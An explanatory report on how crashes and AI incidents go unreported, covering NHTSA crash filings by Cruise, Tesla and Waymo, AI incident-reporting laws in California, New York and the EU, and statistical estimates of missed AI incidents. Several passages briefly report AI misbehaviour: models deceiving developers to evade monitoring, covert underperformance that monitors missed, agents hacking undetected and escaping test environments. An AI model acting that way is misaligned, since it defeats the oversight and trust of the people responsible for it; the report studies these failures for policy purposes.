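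NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports of Level 2 crashes a year, compared with about 2,800 five-day reports from companies with automated driving systems. The Level 2 number looks low, given that those systems are in millions of vehicles and driverless fleets are far smaller. Missing reports may be one reason, but the systems are also used differently. Drivers use Level 2 systems for only part of their driving, often on highways, whereas driverless taxis spend all day in city traffic with the system on. The reporting rules differ too, because a tow-away alone makes a crash reportable only for the taxis. Without the number of miles driven with each system on, no one can tell how much of the difference comes from missing reports.

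NHTSA also expects companies to update 9 percent of Level 2 reports with new information, but only 4 percent of five-day ADS reports. The difference fits its view that driverless cars supply more detail at the start. It could also mean that carmakers hear more about Level 2 crashes from customers and insurers in the following weeks.

Companies have sometimes labelled a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the reverse, which adds the report to the wrong count. NHTSA is working with them to correct this. Its charts leave out crashes whose latest report lists the system type as unknown. Several reports can also describe the same crash. NHTSA links them with a shared identifier, but a missing or incorrect vehicle number can break the link.

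### Late and incomplete filings

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA that required it to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan for improving its compliance. Two months later, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

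Cruise did report this crash, so a simple count of crashes would have been correct throughout. The error was in the written description, the part that matters most to a regulator looking for defects. It left out that the car drove on with the person underneath. The car may have had no time to avoid hitting someone whom another driver had just thrown in front of it, but driving on meant that it had failed to detect what had happened. The car's sensors had recorded the movement, but NHTSA's database contains what the company chose to write. Outside researchers are poorly placed to catch such omissions, since companies can ask NHTSA to keep all or part of the description confidential.

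In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports after receiving numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA planned to examine the cause and extent of the delays and whether any reports were missing or incomplete. Opening the inquiry did not mean NHTSA had found that Tesla broke the order.

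Late reports make the most recent months look safer than they were. They also resemble telescoping if an analyst sorts crashes by report date, because a crash in February then appears in August. NHTSA publishes both the month of each crash and the date of the first report, which allows a rough check. Waymo made a similar mistake for three crashes in its own published files, entering the date it received notice instead of the date of the crash, even though the cars' logs had precise timestamps. It later corrected the entries.

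These cases don't show what share of reportable crashes companies leave out. Measuring that would take an audit like the one in the hospitals. Independent reviewers would sample trips from the vehicle logs, look for collisions, and check whether the company had reported each one to NHTSA.

### Human crashes that the police never record

Crash data for human drivers are less complete than those for driverless cars. The human figures come mainly from police reports, and drivers often settle minor collisions without calling the police. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) cites a 2010 NHTSA estimate that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage go unreported.

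Waymo takes its current estimates of the share of crashes that go unreported to police from a 2023 NHTSA study by Blincoe and colleagues. Its safety page gives this share as 32 percent for injury crashes and 60 percent for property-damage crashes, but further down it gives 31.9 and 69.7 percent. The 69.7 is probably a typo for 59.7, which would round to 60. The discrepancy matters because correcting for a 60 percent unreported share means multiplying the police-reported figure by 2.5, while a 69.7 percent share would require a factor of 3.3.

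If u is the share of human crashes that the police never record, then

**corrected human rate = police-reported rate / (1 − u)**

**reduction = 1 − (1 − u) × (driverless rate / police-reported human rate)**

For injury crashes, this means dividing the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47 percent. Adding 32 percent would be too little, because the 32 percent is a share of all injury crashes, including the unrecorded ones.

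If a driverless fleet reports as many crashes per mile as the police record for human drivers, the uncorrected comparison shows no difference. After the correction, the fleet has 32 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, or 60 percent fewer property-damage crashes, assuming that it reported all of its own crashes.

The correction is larger for property damage because a much smaller share of those crashes is reported to the police. Many of the collisions Waymo reports are very slight. Excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41 percent changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Few drivers would call the police about such a collision, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police statistics would make its cars look much worse than they are.

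### Waymo's 82 percent

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Counting crashes regardless of who was at fault, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers.

The human rate is a local benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes the method used to develop it. The benchmark uses police-reported injury crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo then corrects the rate for underreporting, assuming that the police never record 32 percent of injury crashes.

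The benchmark also counts vehicles instead of crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is the right comparison for a fleet whose cars mostly collide with cars outside the fleet. In 2022, the national rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes per million miles.

Reversing the correction gives a police-reported rate of about 2.56 per million miles. The next table shows what Waymo's result would be with other assumptions about unrecorded crashes. Waymo's own rate is 0.67 in every row.

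| Human injury crashes never recorded | Human rate per million miles | Reduction | Injury crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 74% | About 510 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 79% | About 690 |
| 32% (Waymo's assumption) | 3.77 | 82% | About 840 |
| 50% | 5.13 | 87% | About 1,210 |

The correction for unrecorded crashes by human drivers has little effect on the percentage but a larger effect on the number of crashes avoided. In a September 2026 statement, Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, assuming at least one injured person in each of the 841 crashes that its cars had avoided. About 330 of those crashes come from the correction, so 841 is an estimate and could be too high.

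The correction matters more in cities where Waymo's advantage is smaller. Without it, the reduction would fall from 90 to 85 percent in San Francisco, but from 65 to 49 percent in Los Angeles. Waymo applies the same national share to both cities, although it acknowledges that underreporting may differ between places. It also says this share's uncertainty is hard to quantify, so the confidence intervals around the 82 percent are too narrow.

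Crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle offer a check that doesn't depend on the correction. Waymo reports 0.29 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, also a reduction of 82 percent. Waymo didn't adjust the human rate for unrecorded crashes, because no estimate of them exists. If police miss some of these crashes too, the true reduction is larger.

Other comparisons give smaller reductions. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. This is compatible with the 82 percent figure because the result depends on which crashes a study counts. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarizes an earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80 percent fewer injury crashes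 but only 55 percent fewer police-reported ones.

Waymo's count of injury crashes is probably close to complete, but sensors that detect an impact or an airbag deployment can't detect neck pain that begins the next morning. Waymo bases its counts on the data it first submitted to NHTSA, so injuries reported later could be missing. Classifying crashes also requires judgment. Since October 2024, staff have read the written descriptions and included injuries of unknown severity, which Waymo had previously left out when the severity field did not show an injury.

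Errors of this kind would have to be very large to overturn the result. If Waymo had missed half of its injury crashes, its true rate would be 1.34 per million miles, still 64 percent below the human rate. If the police had also recorded every human injury crash, so that the human rate needed no correction, Waymo's rate would still be 48 percent lower.

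## Legal duties to report AI incidents in California, New York and the European Union

California, New York and the European Union have begun to require reports of harm caused by general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Their rules depend on companies to find an incident, decide that it qualifies and report it. Finding one can be harder than detecting a driverless car crash, which leaves a dent and a sensor log, because a general-purpose model can cause harm in thousands of settings that its developer never sees.

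### Four sets of rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that they must report:

- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this results in death or bodily injury.
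- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades control.

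Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that align it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The insurance publisher IRMI describes the act's reporting rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes how these developers can meet their duty under Article 55.

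| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| What counts | The four kinds of incident above | Aligned with California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
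| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware of the incident | Becoming aware that the model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
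| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the Act |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Depends on the start of the high-risk rules | Published July 2025; the Act allows fines from August 2026 |

Both state laws also require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines apply only to large developers, which in California means those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer in California has the same duty to report but faces no fine under SB 53 for ignoring it.

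The 2024 text of the AI Act set August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so its 2024 start date may be outdated and is worth checking against the current text.

California may soon change its definition. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice in September on making a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable. The resulting recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting and require independent testing. They are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January,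 according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law.

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems by their policy goal, the type of incident they cover and what happens after a report, as well as by features such as who reports and whether near misses count. The four instruments all obtain reports mainly from companies, keep them largely confidential and mostly require them only after harm has occurred. They differ more in the type of incident they cover. The European definition includes violations of fundamental rights, while California's covers only safety and security, so a discriminatory hiring program could be reportable in the European Union but not in California.

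A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs can exclude most of the incidents a regulator could learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have excluded nearly all of them. AI incidents may have a different mix of severity.

### One late fire engine

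Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks emergency calls for fire services in California, New York and Germany. The program runs on a large developer's general-purpose model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. After an update, the program assigns a low priority to some calls about a smell of smoke. A fire engine arrives 20 minutes late, and a resident dies.

A death caused by a model ranking a call badly is probably not reportable in California, even if everyone agrees on the cause. SB 53 counts a single death only if it results from tampering with the model's weights or from loss of control. The law doesn't define "loss of control", but ranking a call badly while doing its assigned job seems to be an ordinary mistake rather than a loss of control. The software company has no duty to report either, because it didn't train the model. New York's law should give the same result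 because it is aligned with California's.

In Germany, the software company would have to report the death once the high-risk rules apply, because the AI Act lists ranking emergency calls as a high-risk use. The model's developer would also have to report it under the code, but only after learning that its model was involved.

The table shows what happens if the facts change.

| What happened | California and New York | Article 73 | EU code |
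|---|---|---|---|
| A resident dies, and everyone accepts the cause | Probably not reportable | Software company reports | Model developer reports |
| A resident dies, but nobody suspects the program | No clock starts | No report in practice | No clock starts |
| The resident coughs for two days and recovers | Below the threshold | Probably not "serious" harm | Probably not "serious" harm |
| A resident dies, but the crew also took a wrong turn | Probably not reportable | Reportable if a causal link is reasonably likely | Reportable if the developer knows of the likely link |
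| The program delays 20,000 calls by a minute each | No single incident | No identifiable victim | No identifiable victim |

In the wrong-turn example, Article 73 requires the software company to report once it is reasonably likely that its system caused the harm, even if the company isn't certain. But the company makes the first judgment about what is likely, and it has a reason to blame the driver.

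The 20,000 short delays could do more damage than the one long delay. If each raises the chance of a death by 1 in 10,000, the update causes two deaths on average, but nobody can tell which two. The statistics would hardly help, because if fires in those 20,000 calls normally kill about 100 people, chance alone moves the total up or down by about ten.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California's SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Under the law's text, a hack that physically harms nobody is reportable only if it is part of a catastrophe costing more than $1 billion or if the model deceived its developer in the way the fourth category describes.

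The computing threshold may exclude even more. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) puts most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, below 10²⁶ operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning and other training. If these models are still below the threshold on that count, SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about them. They could still be above the European threshold.

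Companies can take advantage of limits on what they must report. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari on state laws that required companies to report data breaches but exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

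In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a workshop paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used real events to look for gaps in reporting rules. They drew on AI law and on rules from fields such as public health and finance to write eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They then applied the criteria step by step to ten incidents, varying details such as the number of countries affected. Five incidents qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three required no international response.

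Gomez and colleagues' criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. They worked less well for harms that accumulate. For example, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one such image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, but that millions together would reach 4 or 5. Their criteria include a step that groups incidents with a common cause. SB 53 has no such step, and the AI Act acknowledges that harm can spread at scale but gives no method for adding it up.

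Their other example has no distinct events to group. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many might have the same symptoms without ChatGPT, so this is not a count of people it harmed. But if long conversations with a chatbot make some of them worse, the harm has no clear start or end. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition". A rule that required a report whenever such harm existed would apply permanently, and a rule that required a distinct event would not cover this harm at all.

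They propose that companies instead report any abnormal rise above a baseline, as banks do when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. The fire service could compare average response times before and after each software update, which might reveal the one-minute delays even if nobody could identify a victim. For chatbots, this would require agreed definitions of harm and continuous data, and only the developers have most of that data.

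Gomez and colleagues chose their ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the cases can show that a gap exists but not how many incidents fall into it. Two of the incidents also overlap, because the same Russian disinformation network appears in both. Even if the ten were a random sample, discarding three would be consistent with a discard rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. One of the three was not discarded by mistake, since it concerned military targeting, which the criteria exclude when existing law does.

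The cases are a more direct test of the paper's criteria than of the laws. Gomez and colleagues found the gaps in SB 53 and the AI Act by comparing the legal texts with the results of the exercise. When discussing stolen model weights, they quote a definition from SB 53's whistleblower chapter that includes property damage. The definition that applies to company reports leaves out property damage, so SB 53's gap on stolen weights is wider than the paper describes.

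Some of the scoring also depends on judgment. The paper reports that the Grok images and the psychological harm qualified for escalation at the severity step, which requires level 4, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Another team might have scored them differently. The exercise also could not test whether a company would have discovered the incidents, because all ten were already public.

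### A duty that begins with discovery

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. A company that finds a six-month-old incident and reports it two weeks later has met the deadline, and a company that never discovers an incident doesn't have to report it. Newsom's executive order refers to AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases "undetected for months".

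The incentive can be written as a simple formula. Let R be what it costs a company to report an incident, including the investigation, bad publicity and lost customers. Let F be the fine for concealing it, and q the chance that the state finds out. If the company looks only at these costs, then

**legal cost of discovering an incident = the smaller of R and q × F**

A company faces no legal penalty for an incident it doesn't discover. Suppose that reporting an incident costs $2 million, the fine for concealing one is $1 million, and the state catches one concealed incident in ten. Concealment then costs $100,000 on average, so the company has a financial reason not to report. A $30 million fine would raise that average to $3 million and make reporting cheaper than concealment. But discovering an incident would then cost the company $2 million instead of $100,000, which gives it less reason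 to look for incidents. In the reporting chain, the larger fine therefore increases disclosure (s) but can reduce detection (d).

For example, a company that has ten incidents, detects six and reports half of those will file three reports. If a larger fine makes it report every incident it detects, but it also cuts back its monitoring and detects only two, it will file two reports instead of three.

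Companies have other reasons to look for incidents. An undetected fault can lead to lawsuits, drive away customers or let an intruder stay in the system. These reasons are stronger when the harm falls on the company or its customers than when it falls on strangers who never learn what caused it.

New York's reporting deadline can also start running when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by postponing its formal conclusion. This helps with recognition (r), but it does little when the evidence is in a log that nobody has read.

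An organization that looks harder for incidents may still miss them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) found that its monitors mostly missed a model's covert underperformance.

Some of the rules require companies to look for incidents. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how their products perform after sale, and the code of practice directs developers to search sources such as news reports, social media and incident databases. SB 53 works less directly, by requiring a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it identifies critical safety incidents. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework, but because the developer writes the framework, it can commit to little monitoring and easily comply.

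### Employees, the public and fines

Employees can report an incident even if their company would rather not. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and generally share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. Once an employee has reported an incident through that channel, the company will find it hard to argue that it had not discovered the incident.

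The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who notices something strange in a log may therefore not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but an incident may not count as a violation before the company has failed to report it.

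Members of the public can also file reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the companies' reports, through the portal described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Their reports could reveal harms that a developer can't see, but few people are likely to think of writing to an emergency agency about a chatbot. In a European poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and only 10 percent a government agency. People would probably complain more often to the company itself. The crash-reporting order for automated vehicles treats a customer complaint as notice, whereas SB 53 doesn't define discovery.

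The fines look small for companies of this size. The $1 million maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any large frontier developer in California, and less than half of what a carmaker could be fined for filing a single crash report 90 days late. To impose a fine, the state also needs to learn that a report is missing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and makes enforcement depend on news stories, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group's criticism is fair for the law as passed. California has since passed a law to certify independent organizations that assess AI models, but Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 to develop the application rules.

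Mandatory reporting can still change what companies do. Kesari found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Reporting laws may work better for data breaches than for some AI incidents, because victims of a breach or their banks often notice the fraud, but there may be no victim to complain when a model misleads its developer.

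The opposite approach is to legally protect those who report. Pilots and other aviation workers in the United States can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally can't use the reports for enforcement. Wei and Heim credit these protections, along with early industry involvement, for the system's more than two million reports since 1975. Protection alone is not enough, since a similar system for railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers may be more like the railroads because they compete fiercely and rarely share technical details.

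SB 53 adopts only part of the aviation model. An emergency agency receives the reports, and journalists can't obtain them through public-records requests, but the law doesn't stop the state from using a report against the company that sent it. This gives developers a reason to decide that a borderline incident doesn't qualify.

### California's first annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual summary for the Legislature and governor. The summary will contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents the agency has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the due date but no report yet.

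The agency's report could show whether companies have reported any incidents, which types they reported and how many involved models used inside the company. A few reports of models deceiving their developers would be important news, since an incident can fall into that category without anyone being injured. But the law does not specify which statistics the agency must include.

The summary can't show how many reports are missing. A count of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nobody noticed, that the incidents fell below the threshold or that companies concealed them. If companies have a 50 percent chance of reporting each qualifying incident, independently of the others, the chance that they report none of four incidents is 6 percent. If they have a 10 percent chance of reporting each one, it is 66 percent. A count of zero would therefore be reassuring only if California already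 knew that companies were likely to report qualifying incidents.

The governor's office mentions "dozens of recent incidents" of models escaping test environments, but a low count of reports would not prove concealment either, because most of those incidents may not meet the legal definition. Outsiders could detect a missing report if the total were zero and an incident that clearly qualified were already public. If the total were three or four and no companies were named, they couldn't tell whether it included the known incident.

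Late discoveries will also distort comparisons between years. The summary covers incidents that the agency has reviewed since its previous report, not those that occurred in that period. An incident from March 2026 that a company discovers in February 2027 would first appear in the 2028 summary. The law requires the reporting form to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Unless Cal OES also asks for the discovery date, it can't measure how long incidents remained undetected or check whether companies met the 15-day deadline.

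Reports from the public may also be missing from the summary, because Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Employees' reports to the attorney general go into a separate anonymized summary, also due from January 2027. If that summary described employees' warnings about incidents but Cal OES had received no incident reports from companies, the Legislature would have reason to ask the two offices to compare their files.

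*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, concludes that California will need to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, which could have the same gaps.

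## What share of AI incidents is probably missed

No published study appears to have measured what share of AI incidents organizations fail to report. The closest, *Whose Risks Count?*, starts from events already on file, as the Census Bureau's record checks with crime victims did. It compared 1,901 public incidents with companies' securities filings and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7 percent.

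A survey or regulator that asks directly about incidents should capture a larger share of them than disclosures to investors do, because companies have to tell investors only what a reasonable investor would consider important. One bad chatbot answer rarely matters that much to a company the size of Alphabet, and five very large companies account for 76 percent of the incidents in the sample. Every incident in the sample had also reached a public database, so the comparison doesn't cover incidents that never became public.

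An estimate for AI incidents in general has to combine several indirect methods, none of them reliable on its own.

### Two incomplete lists

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of events from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that N incidents occur. The first list contains n₁ of them, the second contains n₂, and m incidents are on both. The first list's capture rate is n₁/N, which nobody knows because N is unknown. But the second list provides a sample on which to test the first, which contains m of its n₂ incidents. If being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other, the two rates should be about equal:

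**n₁ / N = m / n₂, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m**

If two lists of 100 and 80 incidents share 40, the first list contains half of the second list's incidents. Its 100 incidents should therefore be about half of the total, so the estimated total, N, is 200. Together the lists contain 140 different incidents (100 + 80 − 40), which leaves an estimated 60 on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 95 percent interval for the total is roughly 165 to 230.

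*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which applies related ideas to police crash reports, cites a review by Hook and Regal on the two assumptions that fail most often: that the lists are independent, and that every event is equally likely to be caught. When the second assumption fails, it usually causes the first to fail too.

For example, suppose that 1,000 incidents occur and 100 of them are newsworthy. Two databases, working independently, each catch 60 percent of the newsworthy incidents and 2 percent of the others. Each then lists 78 incidents, and about 36 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 170, when the true number is 1,000. The lists overlap so much because both databases caught mostly newsworthy incidents, and this overlap makes them look far more complete than they are.

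If the lists share k times as many incidents as independent lists would, the true total is k times the formula's estimate, but k can't be calculated from the lists themselves. In the example of 100 and 80, k = 2 would raise the total from 200 to 400, and the number of incidents missing from both lists from 60 to 260.

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

Stanford HAI gives counts for two lists that could, in principle, be compared this way. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The OECD monitor counted 435 in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly figure. These counts cover different periods, so any overlap between them would not be meaningful. Monthly averages give a fairer comparison. The database averaged about 30 incidents a month in 2025, and the monitor averaged 326 in the six months to January 2026.

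The formula's answer then depends almost entirely on the overlap.

| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total in a month | On neither list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 326 | 0 |
| 15 | 652 | 311 |
| 5 | 1,956 | 1,605 |
| 1 | 9,780 | 9,425 |

Researchers could count the overlap, since *Whose Risks Count?* comes with a public dataset that merges both sources with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. But the resulting total would still be unreliable, because some errors would raise it and others would lower it.

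Both lists draw on the news, so they tend to include the same incidents, such as a death that a newspaper links to a chatbot, and to miss the same ones, such as a wrong answer about a refund. This makes the estimated total too low. Adding the AIAAIC Repository as a third list would help only a little. Statistical models can use three lists to estimate how strongly pairs of them depend on each other, but they can't account for incidents that all three miss for the same reason, and AIAAIC also relies heavily on public reports. The counts in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, similarly depend on who publishes, and its largest block of records comes from one independent research site. The registry cautions that none of its counts estimates how often incidents occur.

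Differences in definition make the estimated total too high. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, which the OECD monitor excludes from its incident count. This reduces the overlap between the two sources, and the smaller overlap looks like evidence of many unseen incidents.

Matching errors have a similar effect. *Whose Risks Count?* merged the databases using a language model instructed to keep two records apart if it was unsure whether they described the same incident. This is sensible for a catalogue, because a wrong merge erases an incident, but in capture–recapture every missed match reduces m and raises the estimated total. Differences in dates can also reduce the overlap between lists. Where the records gave both the date on which harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the listing came a median of 117 days later. Two lists for the same month can therefore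 contain different incidents even if both databases eventually include every incident.

Some entries aren't single incidents. The OECD's *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), for example, is a monitor entry about an opinion poll. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses 9,705 entries from the three databases without removing incidents that appear in more than one, so that figure isn't a count of separate incidents.

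Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor for cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries: six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite stories about many users. The OECD monitor had 77, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and composites.

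If all three of those cases were among the database's six, capture–recapture would give a total of six, suggesting that none were missed. With two shared cases the total would be nine, and with one it would be 18. Yet Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded in this way in about 4 million conversations with US users that year. They extrapolated to other chatbots from OpenAI's figures on how many ChatGPT users discuss suicide and how often its models answer badly.

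The 4 million figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and it counts bad responses, most of which probably led to no physical injury, whereas the individual cases in the databases mostly involve death or self-harm. But no plausible correction would close the gap. Capture–recapture can't estimate incidents that have no real chance of appearing on either list, such as a private conversation that never reaches a court or a reporter, so Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a lower bound.

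### From 8 percent to a number of firms

The databases don't show the total number of organizations using AI or the total number of uses. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) argues that this gap threatens to undermine the new reporting laws. A survey does have a known total, and 8 percent of the organizations surveyed by Stanford HAI and McKinsey reported an AI incident, which allows a rough comparison with the databases.

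The United States has about 6 million firms with employees, and 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The arithmetic is:

**6,000,000 × 0.18 × 0.08 = 86,400 firms with at least one incident in a year**

At the survey's average of 4.4 incidents per affected organization, that would be about 380,000 incidents. The AI Incident Database's 362 entries worldwide would be 0.1 percent of that total, and the OECD monitor's pace of 326 a month, or about 3,900 a year, would be 1 percent.

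These totals are almost certainly too high. The survey's respondents were AI governance specialists and people in similar roles, which very small firms don't have. The organizations in the sample were probably much larger than the typical US firm and had more AI systems that could fail. If the chance of an incident is proportional to the number of employees using AI, and an organization with 1,000 such employees has an 8 percent chance each year, then a firm with five would have a chance of about 0.04 percent.

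A more cautious calculation applies the 8 percent only to firms with at least 250 employees, which make up 0.9 percent of the total, or about 54,000. If half of them use AI, about 2,200 would have at least one incident, for a total of about 9,500 incidents. The 362 database entries would still be less than 4 percent of that number.

Even this share makes the database look more complete than it is, because many of its entries happened outside the United States or involved no company that used the AI system, as when a swindler makes a deepfake of a celebrity. In the merged data of *Whose Risks Count?*, misuse by malicious actors accounts for 43 percent of all incidents, and for nearly half of those, no record names an organization that provided or deployed the system.

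The survey could also undercount incidents, because respondents can't report ones they never heard about, or overcount them, because some respondents may have included events that a database editor would reject. The calculation is good evidence that public databases contain a small fraction of the incidents companies recognize. It is too imprecise to distinguish a share of 4 percent from one of 0.1 percent, and it doesn't cover incidents that companies fail to recognize.

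### Injuries and cyberattacks

Other fields have measured undercounts by linking records of the same people or events. *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman et al., 2006) matched Michigan data from the official US survey of employers with other records, including workers' compensation claims. The survey had missed 61 percent of the injuries and illnesses, or as much as 68 percent after adding a capture–recapture estimate of cases that appeared in none of the records.

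Studies of road injuries have found similar undercounting. *Counting the Uncounted* cites a study in Queensland, Australia, in which about two thirds of road-crash injuries had no matching police record. In France, researchers used an injury registry to correct national police counts. The corrected figure was 3.4 times the original, so the police had recorded about 29 percent of the injuries.

These are sudden physical injuries, usually with a known victim and a place where someone could have filed a report. AI incidents often lack both a known victim and a place to report them. If employers and police miss about two thirds of injuries, it would be surprising if companies missed a much smaller share of AI incidents in general. Hospitals, where trained staff watch the patients, missed 86 percent of harm events in one audit and about half in another that counted more kinds of records.

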